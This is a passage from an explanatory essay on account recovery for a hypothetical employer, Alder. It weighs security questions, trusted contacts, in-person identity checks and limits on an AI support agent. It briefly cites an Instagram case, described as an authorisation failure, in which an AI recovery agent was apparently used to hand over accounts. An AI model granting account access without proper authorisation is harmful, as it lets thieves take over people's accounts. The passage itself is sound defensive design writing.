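Older alternatives can also fail. In research that Amft and colleagues review, people who knew an account's owner guessed the answers to security questions in 17% of attempts, and 20% of owners forgot their answers within six months. Trusted contacts did better in a small laboratory study, where 17 of 19 participants used them successfully, but some people forgot whom they had named.

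Alder can confirm Priya's identity fairly easily because it checked her identity when it hired her. She can go to an office with her passport, or a manager who knows her can vouch for her on a video call. The visit is safer, since AI can now imitate a face on video. IDPro says in-person checks are still open to fraud but are much harder to attack on a large scale. If 100 employees a year needed half an hour each, the checks would take 50 hours.

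Not everyone can travel to an office. NIST suggests appointments at community centres, post offices or people's homes for users who can't complete a check online. These appointments would suit a bank or a government service. A social network often has no verified identity to compare with a passport, particularly for an account under an invented name, and more staff wouldn't solve that problem. Such a service has to choose between locking out some owners and letting in some thieves. It can reduce the number of hard cases by getting people to register a second address or print a recovery code while they can still log in.

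### Keeping AI in account recovery

Removing the agent would prevent attacks through it, but Alder would then depend on tired staff for the 3,000 simple resets as well as the 2,000 difficult cases. Check Point, which sells security products, describes the Instagram case as a failure of authorisation but still thinks AI can make support faster. It recommends limiting which actions the AI can start or influence, with permissions that fit the user, the session and the task.

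That seems right for Alder. Sending a link to the address on file is safe enough to automate, though the company might want a second proof for administrators. In difficult cases, the agent can still help without deciding who owns the account. Priya may not remember that her old tablet is still logged in, or that she printed a recovery code two years ago. An agent can ask about these at any hour, explain what to bring to an appointment and book one. A stranger who has the same conversation learns which proofs Alder accepts, but Alder could publish that list on its login page anyway.
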